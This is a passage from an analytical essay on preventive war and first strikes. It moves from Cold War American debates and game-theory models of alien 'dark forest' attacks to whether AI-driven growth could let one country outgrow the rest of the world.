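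Sudden jumps in strength also make it harder for countries to bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to extract more, and the Winter War followed. Powell describes Fearon's later finding that two countries can keep trading territory without fighting as long as each small concession changes the military balance only slightly. Bargaining breaks down if one more concession brings a leap in strength, as control of a mountain pass might. Some weapons programmes bring a similar leap. An atomic bomb, for example, gives a country a great deal of power once it is finished but almost none before then.

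### What past wars show

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war rather than a war of conquest. Even if he was right, a list of wars leaves out the power shifts that passed peacefully, such as Britain's acceptance of the United States as the stronger power around 1900. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) avoids this bias by starting from the shifts. It compares twelve of them among great powers between 1860 and 1945, and argues that the outcome depends mostly on how the declining country plans to fight. In its account, war is likely if that country has a manoeuvre strategy, which aims at a quick victory through rapid movement, but the shift passes peacefully if the country expects a war of attrition, in which each side wears the other down.

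In a later book, Lee extended the comparison to fourteen shifts over two centuries. His cases include Germany's Schlieffen Plan to defeat France quickly and Japan's plan to attack Pearl Harbor. The finding fits Powell's equation, since a quick victory destroys less. But fourteen cases are few, and the causation may be reversed, because a government that already wants war has a reason to plan for a quick victory.

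Motives are also hard to identify afterwards. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that a government may try to avoid blame by provoking its rival into moving first. German leaders in 1914 wanted to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize before they did. Fearon doubts that the wish to stop Russia's rise caused the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks it made them more willing to risk war.

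The same difficulty affects Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. According to a summary in India's World, Barry Posen has argued that Russia invaded because it expected Ukraine's army and its ties to NATO to grow stronger. The timing fits a preventive war, but Vladimir Putin had published an essay the year before arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests that he also wanted the territory for its own sake.

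### American proposals for war, 1945–1954

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it expected to lose that monopoly. According to the military historian Gian Gentile, the idea of striking an enemy before it could attack from the air became widespread among American planners. But it conflicted with a strong national ideal of never striking the first blow, so its supporters were often cryptic about it.

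The American advantage was smaller than it appeared. The historian David Holloway recounts that in May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. The CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

The public argument peaked a year later, during the Korean War. On 25 August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech in Boston comparing a war for peace with the American Revolution, whose patriots he called "aggressors for freedom". *What Are We Waiting For*, a history of the controversy, interprets this as a call for Americans to become aggressors again. The Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson for saying he would carry out a preventive attack if ordered. Time's *Background For War* reported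 that President Truman had silenced official discussion of the subject, though the public kept discussing it.

Supporters of preventive war then focused on the hydrogen bomb. *MAD with Aliens?* describes a 1954 briefing in which a Joint Chiefs study group proposed to President Eisenhower that the United States deliberately bring about a war soon, before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to seriously threaten the American mainland. Another study from the period called people who preferred to rely on retaliation "pseudo-moralists".

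They reasoned that war was bound to happen eventually and would be worse the later it came. The paper calls this mathematically sound, but it holds only if the yearly risk of war does not shrink towards zero. A constant risk of 1% a year makes war more likely than not within 69 years. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance that war ever happens is only about 14%, whereas a preventive war would have made it certain.

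Eisenhower rejected preventive war when a reporter raised it on 11 August 1954 (Eisenhower 1954, *The President's News Conference*). He defined it as a quick police action that avoids a cataclysm later. If several cities would lie in ruins at the end of it, he said, "that isn't preventive war; that is war". When another reporter asked whether his objections were only military, he replied that he also had moral and political ones, but saw no point in going through them when the idea was already unthinkable.

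A top-secret draft policy written for the National Security Council (1954) that December reached the same conclusion in more detail. The Soviet Union could already do serious damage to the United States and devastate its allies, and within about five years it would almost certainly be able to strike a crippling blow. The draft identified only two ways to stop this, a mutual agreement or large-scale military action, and neither the United States nor its main allies would accept the second. It recommended rejecting preventive war and protecting America's ability to retaliate. It predicted that each side would deter the other, although a miscalculation or a technical breakthrough could still lead to war.

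Fearon's model helps explain what they were giving up. They expected that the Soviet Union, once it had plenty of nuclear weapons, would push harder for local gains rather than start a general war. This is the kind of peace a declining power fears. Nikita Khrushchev did push in 1958, when he demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, but the troops stayed. At least in this case, the Soviet Union's stronger position did not let it dictate terms, as Powell's version of the model would suggest.

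The United States may never have had a good opportunity to attack. In 1949 it had about 170 warheads, which its own committee judged too few. By 1954 it had about 1,700, but the Soviet Union had around 150. The Soviet ability to retaliate had grown along with the American ability to win. No nuclear war followed, but one peaceful outcome cannot show how large the risk was.

### Spacecraft as weapons

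In *MAD with Aliens?*, Janne Korhonen of Aalto University in Finland applies these lessons to the risk that frightened aliens would attack humanity.

They would have some reason to be afraid, because any fast spacecraft can be used as a bomb, as in *The Killing Star*. Korhonen gives the energy that 1,000 kilograms would release on impact, in gigatons (billions of tonnes) of TNT.

| Speed as a fraction of light speed | Energy released (gigatons) |
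|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.709 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 |
| 0.75 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 130.8 |

One tonne moving at half the speed of light carries about half the explosive power of the world's nuclear weapons, which Korhonen puts at 6.5 gigatons in total. The much heavier Project Daedalus, a 1970s British design for an uncrewed starship, would hit with about 145 gigatons at 12% of light speed. By Korhonen's rough calculation, a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect its heat 12 to 24 hours before impact. Either craft could devastate a country or more, but probably not wipe out a species. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released several hundred times as much energy as Daedalus would.

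Korhonen expects fear to be greatest among civilizations that can travel within their own planetary system but have not settled other systems. Everyone they care about lives on one or a few worlds, so a single attack could be fatal. A civilization spread over many stars has much less to fear, and little to gain by taking an inhabited planet when asteroids offer the same materials without a fight. But a colony might be as frightened as a home world, because it would be too far away to rely on others, and it would make its own decisions about war.

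Such a civilization might attack out of fear alone, as in the dark forest hypothesis. Korhonen adds that its neighbour could destroy it by accident.

In Fearon's account, a declining country attacks to avoid giving up land or influence later, but civilizations around different stars have little to bargain over. A neighbour's growth therefore threatens only their survival, and only if the neighbour might attack or cause a disaster. This makes their motive for preventive war narrower than a country's, but potentially stronger.

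### The odds of retaliation

Korhonen's case against an attack assumes that civilizations weigh risks against benefits and have no need to destroy those they have no reason to fear. It also assumes that technology eventually reaches practical limits, so even advanced civilizations remain vulnerable. Some attacks will get through any defence, on these assumptions, and an attacker can never reach every target. Finally, the case assumes that peaceful intentions may be impossible to verify and that nothing travels faster than light.

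An attacker that wants to escape retaliation must succeed in four ways. It has to identify every important target, hit them all with enough force, destroy the victim's ability to strike back for good, and avoid provoking any other civilization that might be watching. If these have probabilities P₁ to P₄, the chance of being attacked in return is

P(punished) = 1 − P₁P₂P₃P₄

With 95% confidence in each step, the chance is 18.5%, and with 90% it is 34%. To keep it below 4%, the attacker needs about 99% confidence in every step.

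Human governments have apparently regarded much smaller losses as unacceptable. Korhonen cites an American and Russian study that assumed the ability to destroy any ten of the enemy's cities was enough to deter an attack. Even the ten largest cities in the United States held only 7.9% of its population. Korhonen therefore suggests that a threat to destroy between 1% and 10% of a civilization may deter it, and a craft like Daedalus might be able to do that much damage.

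The attacker would also have poor information. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, they would be about 200 light-years apart on average, so at least 400 years would pass between the events the attacker saw and the arrival of its weapons. With 100,000 civilizations, the delay would be almost 900 years. Old technology also stays in use after better technology exists. A sixteenth-century captain who saw the sails of pleasure boats off a modern resort might think his galleon had nothing to fear. Aliens who picked up simple radio signals could make the same mistake, or the signals could be a decoy sent by a powerful civilization to expose aggressors.

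Survivors of an attack would be dangerous too. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people could repopulate the Earth to seven billion in little more than 700 years at 1% annual growth. Growth at that rate would take about 1,400 years, and 700 years would require 2%. Either period is short for an attacker that wants permanent safety, and settlements far from Earth might keep their technology and strike back much sooner.

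For these reasons, Korhonen thinks that a preventive attack on humanity is unlikely and that deliberately sending radio messages to aliens is fairly low-risk. Interstellar probes call for more caution, because a frightened civilization might mistake one for a weapon, especially if the probe hit something.

The formula overstates the danger to the attacker because it assumes that any failure is punished. Survivors would have to work out who attacked them, build a weapon and get it past the attacker's defences. If they managed this one time in five, the 18.5% would fall to less than 4%.

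Korhonen's argument also leaves out the risk of doing nothing. A civilization that saw a 30% chance of its neighbour one day destroying it would prefer to attack, even at an 18.5% risk of being destroyed in retaliation. The American studies of the 1950s made this kind of comparison, and Korhonen's conclusion follows only if the risk of doing nothing is low. That risk may be low, since fear of retaliation should restrain the neighbour too, but this fear would not restrain a neighbour able to destroy everything in one strike.

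### What faster growth changes

Korhonen's argument has a gap that matters for a fast-growing neighbour. It covers civilizations that can never be a threat, which are not worth attacking, and those that already are, which can retaliate. Humanity may fall between the two. If it cannot retaliate today but could within a few centuries, an attack now might be both safe and worthwhile. Korhonen acknowledges this by comparing hostile aliens to the United States before the first Soviet bomb, when it could strike hard but had less time to do so each year.

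Between stars, a weapon's long travel time largely closes the window for a preventive strike. The target needs much the same technology to retaliate as to attack, so faster growth brings both abilities sooner, while the weapon takes just as long to arrive. If going from early industry to dangerous technology takes 300 years, Luo Ji's figure, a strike at half light speed must come from within 100 light-years. If the target develops twice as fast, the attacker must be within 50 light-years, a region with only an eighth as many stars, so faster growth protects the target from most of the civilizations that might fear it.

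Growth raises both the risk of attacking a target and the risk of leaving it alone. An attacker with 95% confidence in each of Korhonen's four steps faces an 18.5% risk of retaliation. If the target settles other planets while the weapons are in flight, and this reduces the chance of destroying its ability to retaliate to 50%, the risk rises to 57%. Leaving the target alone becomes riskier because it is more likely to become dangerous, but that risk can never exceed the chance that the target would be willing to attack, or careless enough to cause a disaster, once it was able to. When the target is already almost certain to become that strong, faster growth adds little to the motive for attacking but continues to raise the risk of retaliation.

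Rapid growth therefore mostly supports Korhonen's conclusion for distant civilizations, but weakens it for a very close neighbour or one that has already stationed weapons in the target's planetary system. Korhonen replies that anyone who had prepared such weapons would have been foolish to wait until humans developed technology. That is a good argument against a watcher determined to exterminate all life, but a weaker argument against a watcher that tolerates harmless species and acts only against those that become dangerous.

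Countries on Earth are in the close neighbour's position. A missile crosses an ocean in about half an hour, so its target cannot become much stronger before it arrives. A rival's rapid progress therefore increases the temptation to strike before the rival can retaliate. After that, the threat of retaliation deters an attack. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, when neither country had a bomb. No country has yet tried to disarm one that already had nuclear weapons.

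## Game models of striking first when others may be watching

A civilization that has just discovered a neighbour around another star does not know who else could intervene if it struck first, whereas a country considering a preventive strike usually does. Game theorists initially modelled first contact with two players, using models that grew out of the Cold War, and later added civilizations that neither player has seen.

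### Two players who fear each other

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same. This is a Hobbesian trap, in which two parties attack out of fear though neither wants to fight.

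Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argued that contact with aliens would be such a trap. They started from an influential view in the philosophy of language, that words get their meaning from the way people use them. On this view, a person has to interact with the speakers of an unknown language to learn it. Civilizations that could only exchange signals, with decades between question and answer, would therefore never understand each other well enough to calm each other's fears. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis then applied to first contact a two-player game of the Cold War in which war is the "risk-dominant" outcome, meaning that attacking is the better bet for a player who thinks the other equally likely to attack or hold back.

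The model by Ou shows how war can be the safer bet even when peace is better for everyone. Suppose that a strike succeeds with probability q, and that a failed strike reveals the attacker, whose target then strikes back with the same chance of success. If q is 0.7, a civilization's chances of survival are:

| | The other side waits | The other side means to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100% | 30% |
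| Strike first | 79% | 79% |

A civilization that strikes first dies only if its own strike fails and the return strike succeeds, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. Peace is stable if each side expects the other to wait, because neither has a reason to attack. But war is stable too, because a civilization that expects an attack raises its chance of survival from 30% to 79% by attacking first. If the other side is equally likely to attack or wait, waiting gives a 65% chance of survival and striking first gives 79%.

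Let r be the probability that the other side will strike, K the cost of striking and M the loss from extinction. Striking first is then better when

r > 1 − q + K/(qM)

With q at 0.7 and a negligible cost, the threshold is 30%. In Ou's formula, the threshold never falls below 1 − q, however large M is, because the attacker risks extinction as well. Even a civilization that put survival above everything, as Liu's first axiom requires, would therefore not be bound to strike at the slightest suspicion.

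The table applies only if the first strike lands before the other side has launched its own. This is a strong assumption between stars, because destroying a planet does not stop a projectile that has already left it, and a strike at half light speed takes a century to cross 50 light-years. At that distance, striking first helps only if the neighbour would otherwise have launched more than a century after the attacker, so the attacker is relying on a forecast at least that long.

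Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis concluded that contact with aliens is an underestimated threat to human survival. They considered even publicising where aliens live dangerous, since someone could easily send them a message. However, they did not recommend attacking, and wrote that such a conclusion "might be premature".

Their argument about language may matter less than they thought, because even a perfect translation would not show whether a friendly message was sincere. In Ou's analysis, a signal is credible only if a hostile sender would lose too much by faking it. Irreversible disarmament might meet that condition, but a fast-growing civilization could give up its weapons and build better ones before its neighbour saw that it had disarmed.

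### When growth tips the balance

The chain of suspicion in Liu's novel seems to make fear grow without limit, since each side fears the other's fear. Ou expresses this as a sequence of estimates. Let π be the probability that the other side will strike whatever happens, and F(r) the share of peaceful civilizations that would strike if they thought an attack had probability r. Each round of reasoning then gives

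rₙ₊₁ = π + (1 − π)F(rₙ)

If F(r) equals r, an initial fear of 10% rises to 19%, 27% and 34%, and eventually to certainty. But this requires some peaceful civilizations to attack when they are hardly afraid. If they all have the 30% threshold from the table, none would strike at a fear of 10%, so fear stays at that level. If fear starts above 30%, they all strike at once.

Technological growth enters the model through π, which Ou calculates with the threat formula described earlier. If a neighbour has a 10% chance of being hostile already and there is no growth, π is 10%. Peace is then possible but fragile, because striking is risk-dominant whenever q is above (1 − π)/2, here 45%. Adding a 25% chance of a technological explosion raises π to 32.5%, which is above the threshold where war becomes the only stable outcome, although nobody's intentions have changed.

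This result depends on Ou's assumption that a neighbour able to attack will attack. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) separated the ability to attack from the choice to do so, in a simulation with a strong civilization and a weaker one that might overtake it. Technology followed an S-curve, and an attack instantly destroyed any weaker civilization within reach. When attacking carried no penalty, the strong civilization always attacked. In another version, both civilizations faced a moral penalty for attacking, a tenth as large as the loss from being destroyed. If the strong civilization knew that its rival faced the same penalty, and thought about how the rival would reason, it never attacked, even when it was nearly certain of being overtaken.

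Attacks returned when the strong civilization thought there was a 50% chance that its rival had no such scruples. If it also put the chance of being overtaken above 75%, it attacked in between 14% and 23% of trials. The margin of error on each figure is almost 25 percentage points, but attacks occurred at all four such settings and at none where the rival's scruples were known. In this model, a neighbour's growth leads to an attack only when its intentions are also in doubt, whereas Fearon's declining country may attack a rival whose intentions it fully understands.

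Two other analyses from 2026 give conditions for striking in which growth has no term of its own. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, summarises both. In Kwan Hong Tan's two-player model, a civilization that receives a signal should strike if

μ ≥ C/D

This has the form of an ordinary rule for taking precautions, which is to act once the probability of harm reaches the loss from acting divided by the harm avoided. Ou's condition is the same rule with the risk of a return strike counted as part of that loss. Growth matters under this rule only if it makes the harm more likely or more severe.

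Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, analyse a situation from Liu's novels in which two or more civilizations have found the same planet. Each values the planet's destruction at v but would rather another civilization fired, because firing has a cost c. As the number of civilizations increases, the probability that at least one fires approaches 1 − c/v. If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, each of two civilizations fires with a probability of 90%, while each of a hundred fires with a probability of about 2%. The planet's chance of destruction falls only from 99% to 90%, and this result doesn't depend on any of the civilizations growing technologically.

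Ou also simulated a small universe in which civilizations appear at random, grow, learn from the strikes they see, and make decisions using formulas like those above. In a typical run, peaceful civilizations struck 36% of the others they found. The share fell to 18% without sudden fivefold jumps in capability, and to zero without any growth or differences in strength. Peaceful civilizations mostly struck weak ones, attacking 68% of those at least five times weaker than themselves, 1% of their equals, and none that were stronger.

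That pattern resembles the technological explosion in Liu's novel, but the simulated civilizations struck the weak mainly because doing so was safe and took few resources. When Ou made strikes use a hundred times more resources, the share fell to 1%. In a separate simulation, where civilizations inherited their strategies instead of reasoning, striking almost died out. The civilizations that a striker found had usually not found the striker, so destroying them rarely removed a threat. Ou chose the settings, so the percentages can't be applied to the real galaxy, but the simulations show how much the two-player table depends on both sides having seen each other.

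### Hidden witnesses

In Ou's simulation, the share fell from 36% to 14% when each strike had a 60% chance of exposing the attacker to everyone else. Yu et al. (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, had made this point in words, arguing that an attacker can never be sure that a more advanced civilization is not watching. Similarly, a hunter who shoots a child in the forest may find other hunters coming after him. Yu et al. therefore revised Liu's rule so that a civilization should hide to avoid unknown risks and leave alone any civilizations it discovers. Korhonen's formula for the risk of retaliation also allows for undetected witnesses.

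How much this should deter an attacker depends on how visible a strike is. If an impact as energetic as the one that killed the dinosaurs released its energy within a second, it would briefly add less than a thousandth to the light of a Sun-like star. Accelerating the projectile over a year would take about a forty-billionth of the star's output. A witness would have to be watching the attacker's or the target's star very closely, and a witness that saw only the impact would still have to work out who was responsible. The danger to the attacker comes mostly from civilizations advanced enough to watch every star all the time, which are also the ones it would least want to provoke.

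In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) treat the unseen civilizations as a reason for optimism. Their argument starts from the sound premise that if humanity ever detected one civilization nearby, there would probably be many more. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, the chance of at least one within 100 light-years would be about 50%. With only a hundred, it would be less than one in 10,000. Finding a close neighbour would therefore favour the larger number by several thousand to one. Similarly, Grimaldi (2026) finds in *Undetected past contacts with technological species* that if even a few signals were detectable near Earth today, very many others must have passed unnoticed in the past.

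The second step is the inference from survival, which Jebari also made to Andrews, that something must be keeping so many civilizations from attacking. With the numbers in Ou's table, peace is stable if each side thinks an attack is less than 30% likely, so the argument does not have to prove that the neighbour is harmless.

Jebari and Asker leave open what mechanism prevents attacks, and the danger to a growing civilization depends on it. If potential attackers hold back because they fear witnesses, newcomers are protected along with everyone else. If older civilizations keep the peace by destroying anyone who expands too quickly, as Sagan and Newman imagined, a fast-growing newcomer is the most likely target. There may also be no such mechanism, since humans have been noticeable for too short a time for most potential attackers to have responded.

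### Dam's theorem

Harvey Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, asked how strong a case for striking a neighbour can be if it considers only that neighbour. Dam assumes that a civilization can never be sure it has found all its neighbours, because a search can always miss someone. In the model, the civilization can strike the neighbour it has found, collaborate with it, or do neither, and it wants to survive for as many periods as possible.

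Suppose one of these choices is better than another if nobody else acts, and gives m more periods of survival on average. An unseen party might act, though, by attacking the civilization, helping it, or striking the neighbour. Dam proves that the choice remains better, whatever else the civilization believes, only if the probability of such action is at most

m/(m + a(n − 1))

Here, *a* is the chance of surviving a period in which nobody attacks, and *n* is the number of periods after the present one. The formula applies when *n* is at least 2 and an unseen party might be close enough to respond by the next period. Its value is always below one half.

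Dam's main example is a neighbour known to be an aggressor, which should be the easiest case for striking first. The civilization has a 90% chance of surviving each quiet period. The neighbour will attack in every period after the first, and each attack succeeds 99% of the time. A first strike destroys the neighbour 90% of the time. The table gives the probability that the civilization survives to the start of each period.

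| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 2.63 |
| Do neither | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.91 |

The strike gains 0.72 periods, so with a = 0.9 and n = 2 the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445.

This number comes from the case in which unseen parties would make a strike most regrettable. They would destroy the aggressor anyway, then protect the civilization if it had held back but attack it if it had struck. In that case, holding back gives almost 2.8 periods and striking only about 1.9, a loss of 0.9. A 44.5% chance of that loss balances a 55.5% chance of gaining 0.722.

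The threshold falls as the civilization looks further ahead, from 0.398 with six later periods to 0.039 with two hundred. Even without enemies, a civilization that faces a 10% risk of extinction in every period lasts only about ten periods on average, so a strike can gain it only about seven. A powerful ally that removed that risk could add almost 180 periods, but the civilization might lose that ally by striking. This part of the result depends on extremely capable allies. If the best ally could raise survival only from 90% to 95% a period, the threshold would never fall below about 0.30.

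Other assumptions about the unseen parties also raise the threshold. If none of them would ever help, it stays at about 0.47 in this example however far ahead the civilization looks. If they are all too far away for any response to arrive before the fifth of six later periods, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768. But the civilization cannot be sure they are all that far away, because it might have missed a closer one. The theorem does not apply if a civilization knows that every alternative to striking would destroy it, because it then loses nothing by striking.

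Dam stresses that the results are not recommendations. An argument for restraint or collaboration is also weak if it considers only the neighbour. One of Dam's examples, though contrived, shows that unseen parties can even make a strike the safer choice. In it, a powerful hostile civilization with a single weapon has already found the civilization that must decide whether to strike its neighbour. If the deciding civilization strikes, it reveals itself to a much weaker enemy, which attacks it first and usually fails. The powerful civilization is then less sure that its target will still be there, so it fires at another civilization. Out of seven periods, the deciding civilization survives for 4.87 on average if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing, although its neighbour was never a threat.

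Striking can still be right when the probability is above the threshold, but the decision then depends on what the unseen parties would do, so the attacker needs some reason to expect one reaction over another. Whether the probability exceeds the threshold depends partly on how many periods the attacker considers. If the chance of an unseen party acting were 0.1% per period, it would be well under 1% over the three-period example, and a strike against a known aggressor would be an easy choice. Over two hundred periods it would be about 18%, far above the threshold of 3.9%. A civilization that attacks to secure its long-term future therefore has the least justification for ignoring how unseen parties might react.

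### A growing neighbour among unseen ones

Dam's model does not include growth, since every probability stays the same from one period to the next. But the formula also covers a neighbour that might become an aggressor, so it can be used to calculate how much growth could add to the case for striking. The table uses the numbers from the three-period example and assumes that a neighbour that survives a strike always retaliates.

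| Chance that the neighbour becomes an aggressor | Periods gained by striking | Threshold for unseen action |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 75% | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.72 | 0.445 |

Evidence that a neighbour is growing fast might raise the estimated chance that it is an aggressor from 25% to 75%, which would make the case for striking much more robust. At most, such evidence could make it certain that the neighbour is an aggressor, and even then the case fails under some beliefs that give unseen parties a 50% chance of acting.

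If a weak civilization can become deadly within 300 years, as Luo Ji argues, so can every other weak civilization in the region, including those the attacker has missed or dismissed as harmless. Some of them could learn to detect a strike and respond to it during the century it spends in flight. Rapid growth therefore raises both the estimated danger of the neighbour and the chance that an unseen civilization will act. None of these models shows which effect is larger.

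Countries on Earth face much less of this uncertainty, so a rival's growth matters more to their decisions. When Americans debated preventive war in the summer of 1950, they knew that the Soviet Union was the only other country with an atomic bomb. China surprised them by entering the Korean War that autumn, but they had misjudged a country they already knew about.

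## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country might gain power over its neighbours without attacking anyone, by growing faster than they do for long enough. At the extreme, it would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". No country has ever had one. The closest historical test is Britain, which industrialised decades before any other country.

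### Britain's head start

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated each country's share of world output. His figures for 1700 are rough.

| Year | Britain | China | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 2.9% | 22.3% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 32.9% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| 1870 | 9.0% | 17.1% | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| 1913 | 8.2% | 8.8% | 18.9% | 8.7% |

Britain never produced as much as a tenth of the world's output, but it defeated China, whose economy was several times larger. The First Opium War began in 1839, after Chinese officials destroyed about 1,000 tonnes of opium that British merchants were smuggling into the country. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamship belonging to the East India Company, could tow sailing warships up shallow rivers against wind and current. Chinese war junks carried small guns, and gunners in many coastal forts could not turn their cannon to follow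 a moving ship. In 1842 the British fleet went up the Yangtze and blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. China then gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars.

Industrial growth explains the steam engines, the cheap iron and much of the money behind the fleet, but only part of the military gap. Britain had begun conquering India in 1757, when it had hardly any factories, and constant wars in Europe had already improved its guns and ships. Growth also did not make the war inevitable, since a motion in the House of Commons condemning the government's conduct towards China failed by only nine votes.

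China's troubles also made Britain's rise look steeper. Between 1820 and 1870, the Chinese economy went from 6.3 to 1.9 times the size of Britain's. If Chinese output had stayed level, the ratio in 1870 would have been about 2.3, so British growth accounts for most of the change. The rest came from a fall in Chinese output, largely because of the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed perhaps 20 million people.

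Other countries caught up with Britain at very different speeds. The American economy overtook Britain's soon after 1870, and Germany's had done so by 1913. Britain had tried to prevent this by forbidding skilled craftsmen to emigrate until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and left for America in 1789. He had a mill running in Rhode Island the next year.

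Faster growth helped some countries pull ahead of others, but politics did much to determine how long their lead lasted. The United States used steamships to force Japan to open its ports in 1854. In 1905, Japan destroyed a Russian fleet with battleships it had bought from British shipyards. China faced the same foreign technology at about the same time but took far longer to catch up. Japan's new government reorganized the country to catch up, while China's rulers disagreed about whether to change at all.

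### How accelerating growth enlarges a lead

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether AI could give one country a much bigger lead than Britain had. He leaves aside whether rivals would use force to stop it.

Since equal exponential growth leaves relative size unchanged, Davidson's argument depends on growth becoming hyperbolic, which might happen once AI lets countries turn output directly into more workers. Suppose that countries neither trade nor copy one another, and that each one's growth rate is proportional to its output Y:

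dY/dt = kY²

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Take two economies of 60 and 40 units that grow at first by 3% and 2% a year, so that k is 0.0005.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, about 17 years behind. This lag is modest when the larger economy is growing by 3% a year, but by year 33 the larger economy is growing at a rate of 300% a year, and the same lag leaves the smaller one with 2% of output.

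The equation reaches infinity four months later, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Davidson imagines a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which at today's 3% growth puts it 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

### Objections to the argument

Because countries trade, their growth depends on the size of their whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries producing the other 75% traded with one another, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would therefore need to produce more than half of world output. It could then refuse to trade and still pull ahead, or insist on terms that preserved its lead.

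Davidson thinks a leader in AI could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce 72% of the world total. China, starting from about 20%, would produce two thirds.

But most of Britain's rise came before 1820, when steam power was still scarce. From 1700 to 1870, by Maddison's figures, British output rose only a little more than threefold relative to the rest of the world's. A rise of that size would give the United States just over half of world output. America and its closest allies already produce slightly more than half at market exchange rates, but under 40% after adjusting for price differences between countries.

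A second difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. Davidson replies that a leading country could accept a temporary loss. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output by two thirds, a country with 60% of world output would still have 60% of the total. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss.

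This reply assumes that the leader suffers no more than the others. If its output fell by two thirds and theirs by only one third, its share would drop from 60% to 43%, and the rest of the world would outgrow it.

Technological diffusion, the spread of technology by trade, copying or theft, is a harder problem for Davidson. Followers can copy technologies that a leader has to discover, which helped Japan, South Korea and China grow much faster than the United States for decades. Even an announcement can reveal a lot. When OpenAI announced o1, the first of its AI models to reason at length before answering, it published a graph showing that longer reasoning brought better results. Davidson thinks this alone made similar models much easier to build.

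Trade would spread the technology further. American AI systems might design far better robots, but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. The most profitable plan could be to have the AI systems tell workers in German factories how to build the robots, which would then build the next generation there. American companies would compete for this business even though each sale reduced their country's lead. To stop them, the government would have to ban many profitable exports, which would make Americans poorer and shut out friendly democracies.

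Davidson sees two situations in which a government might do this. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the country. Or a bloc led by the United States could try to outgrow authoritarian states, for security or ideological reasons, by extending its existing export controls on AI chips.

Members of such a bloc might fear setting a precedent. If 51 out of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop regions from breaking away. He also suggests that AI might help countries make binding promises never to split. Such promises would solve the commitment problem Fearon described, but nobody has shown how to make them binding.

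Davidson tentatively concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world only if it produced more than half of world output and made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

### Resources in space and nuclear deterrence

A country might also pull ahead by taking resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth, so a country that collected the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else. It is unclear whether this could turn a moderate lead into domination, because a country with 60% of world output might collect only 60% of the new energy. It could collect more if it arrived first and could keep others out. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space but has no means of enforcement.

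A country could more easily make a temporary lead permanent by expanding into space. If technology has a ceiling, followers will eventually match the leader's technology. But if the leader took 90% of the solar system's energy while it still had 90% of world output, its rivals would have only a tenth of the energy even after they caught up technologically.

Even 90% of world output might not give a country a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's and roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either, because both can threaten its cities with nuclear weapons. China had no comparable way to hurt Britain in 1842. To dominate a nuclear power, the leading country would have to find and destroy its missiles or reliably shoot them down. A large technological lead might make that possible one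 day, but a country could have most of the world's output well before then.

### Whether a lead of months would be enough

Diffusion can keep followers close only if they copy quickly compared with how fast the leader grows. If followers reach the leader's present level after a lag L, and the leader's output doubles every d, then

leader/follower = 2^(L/d)

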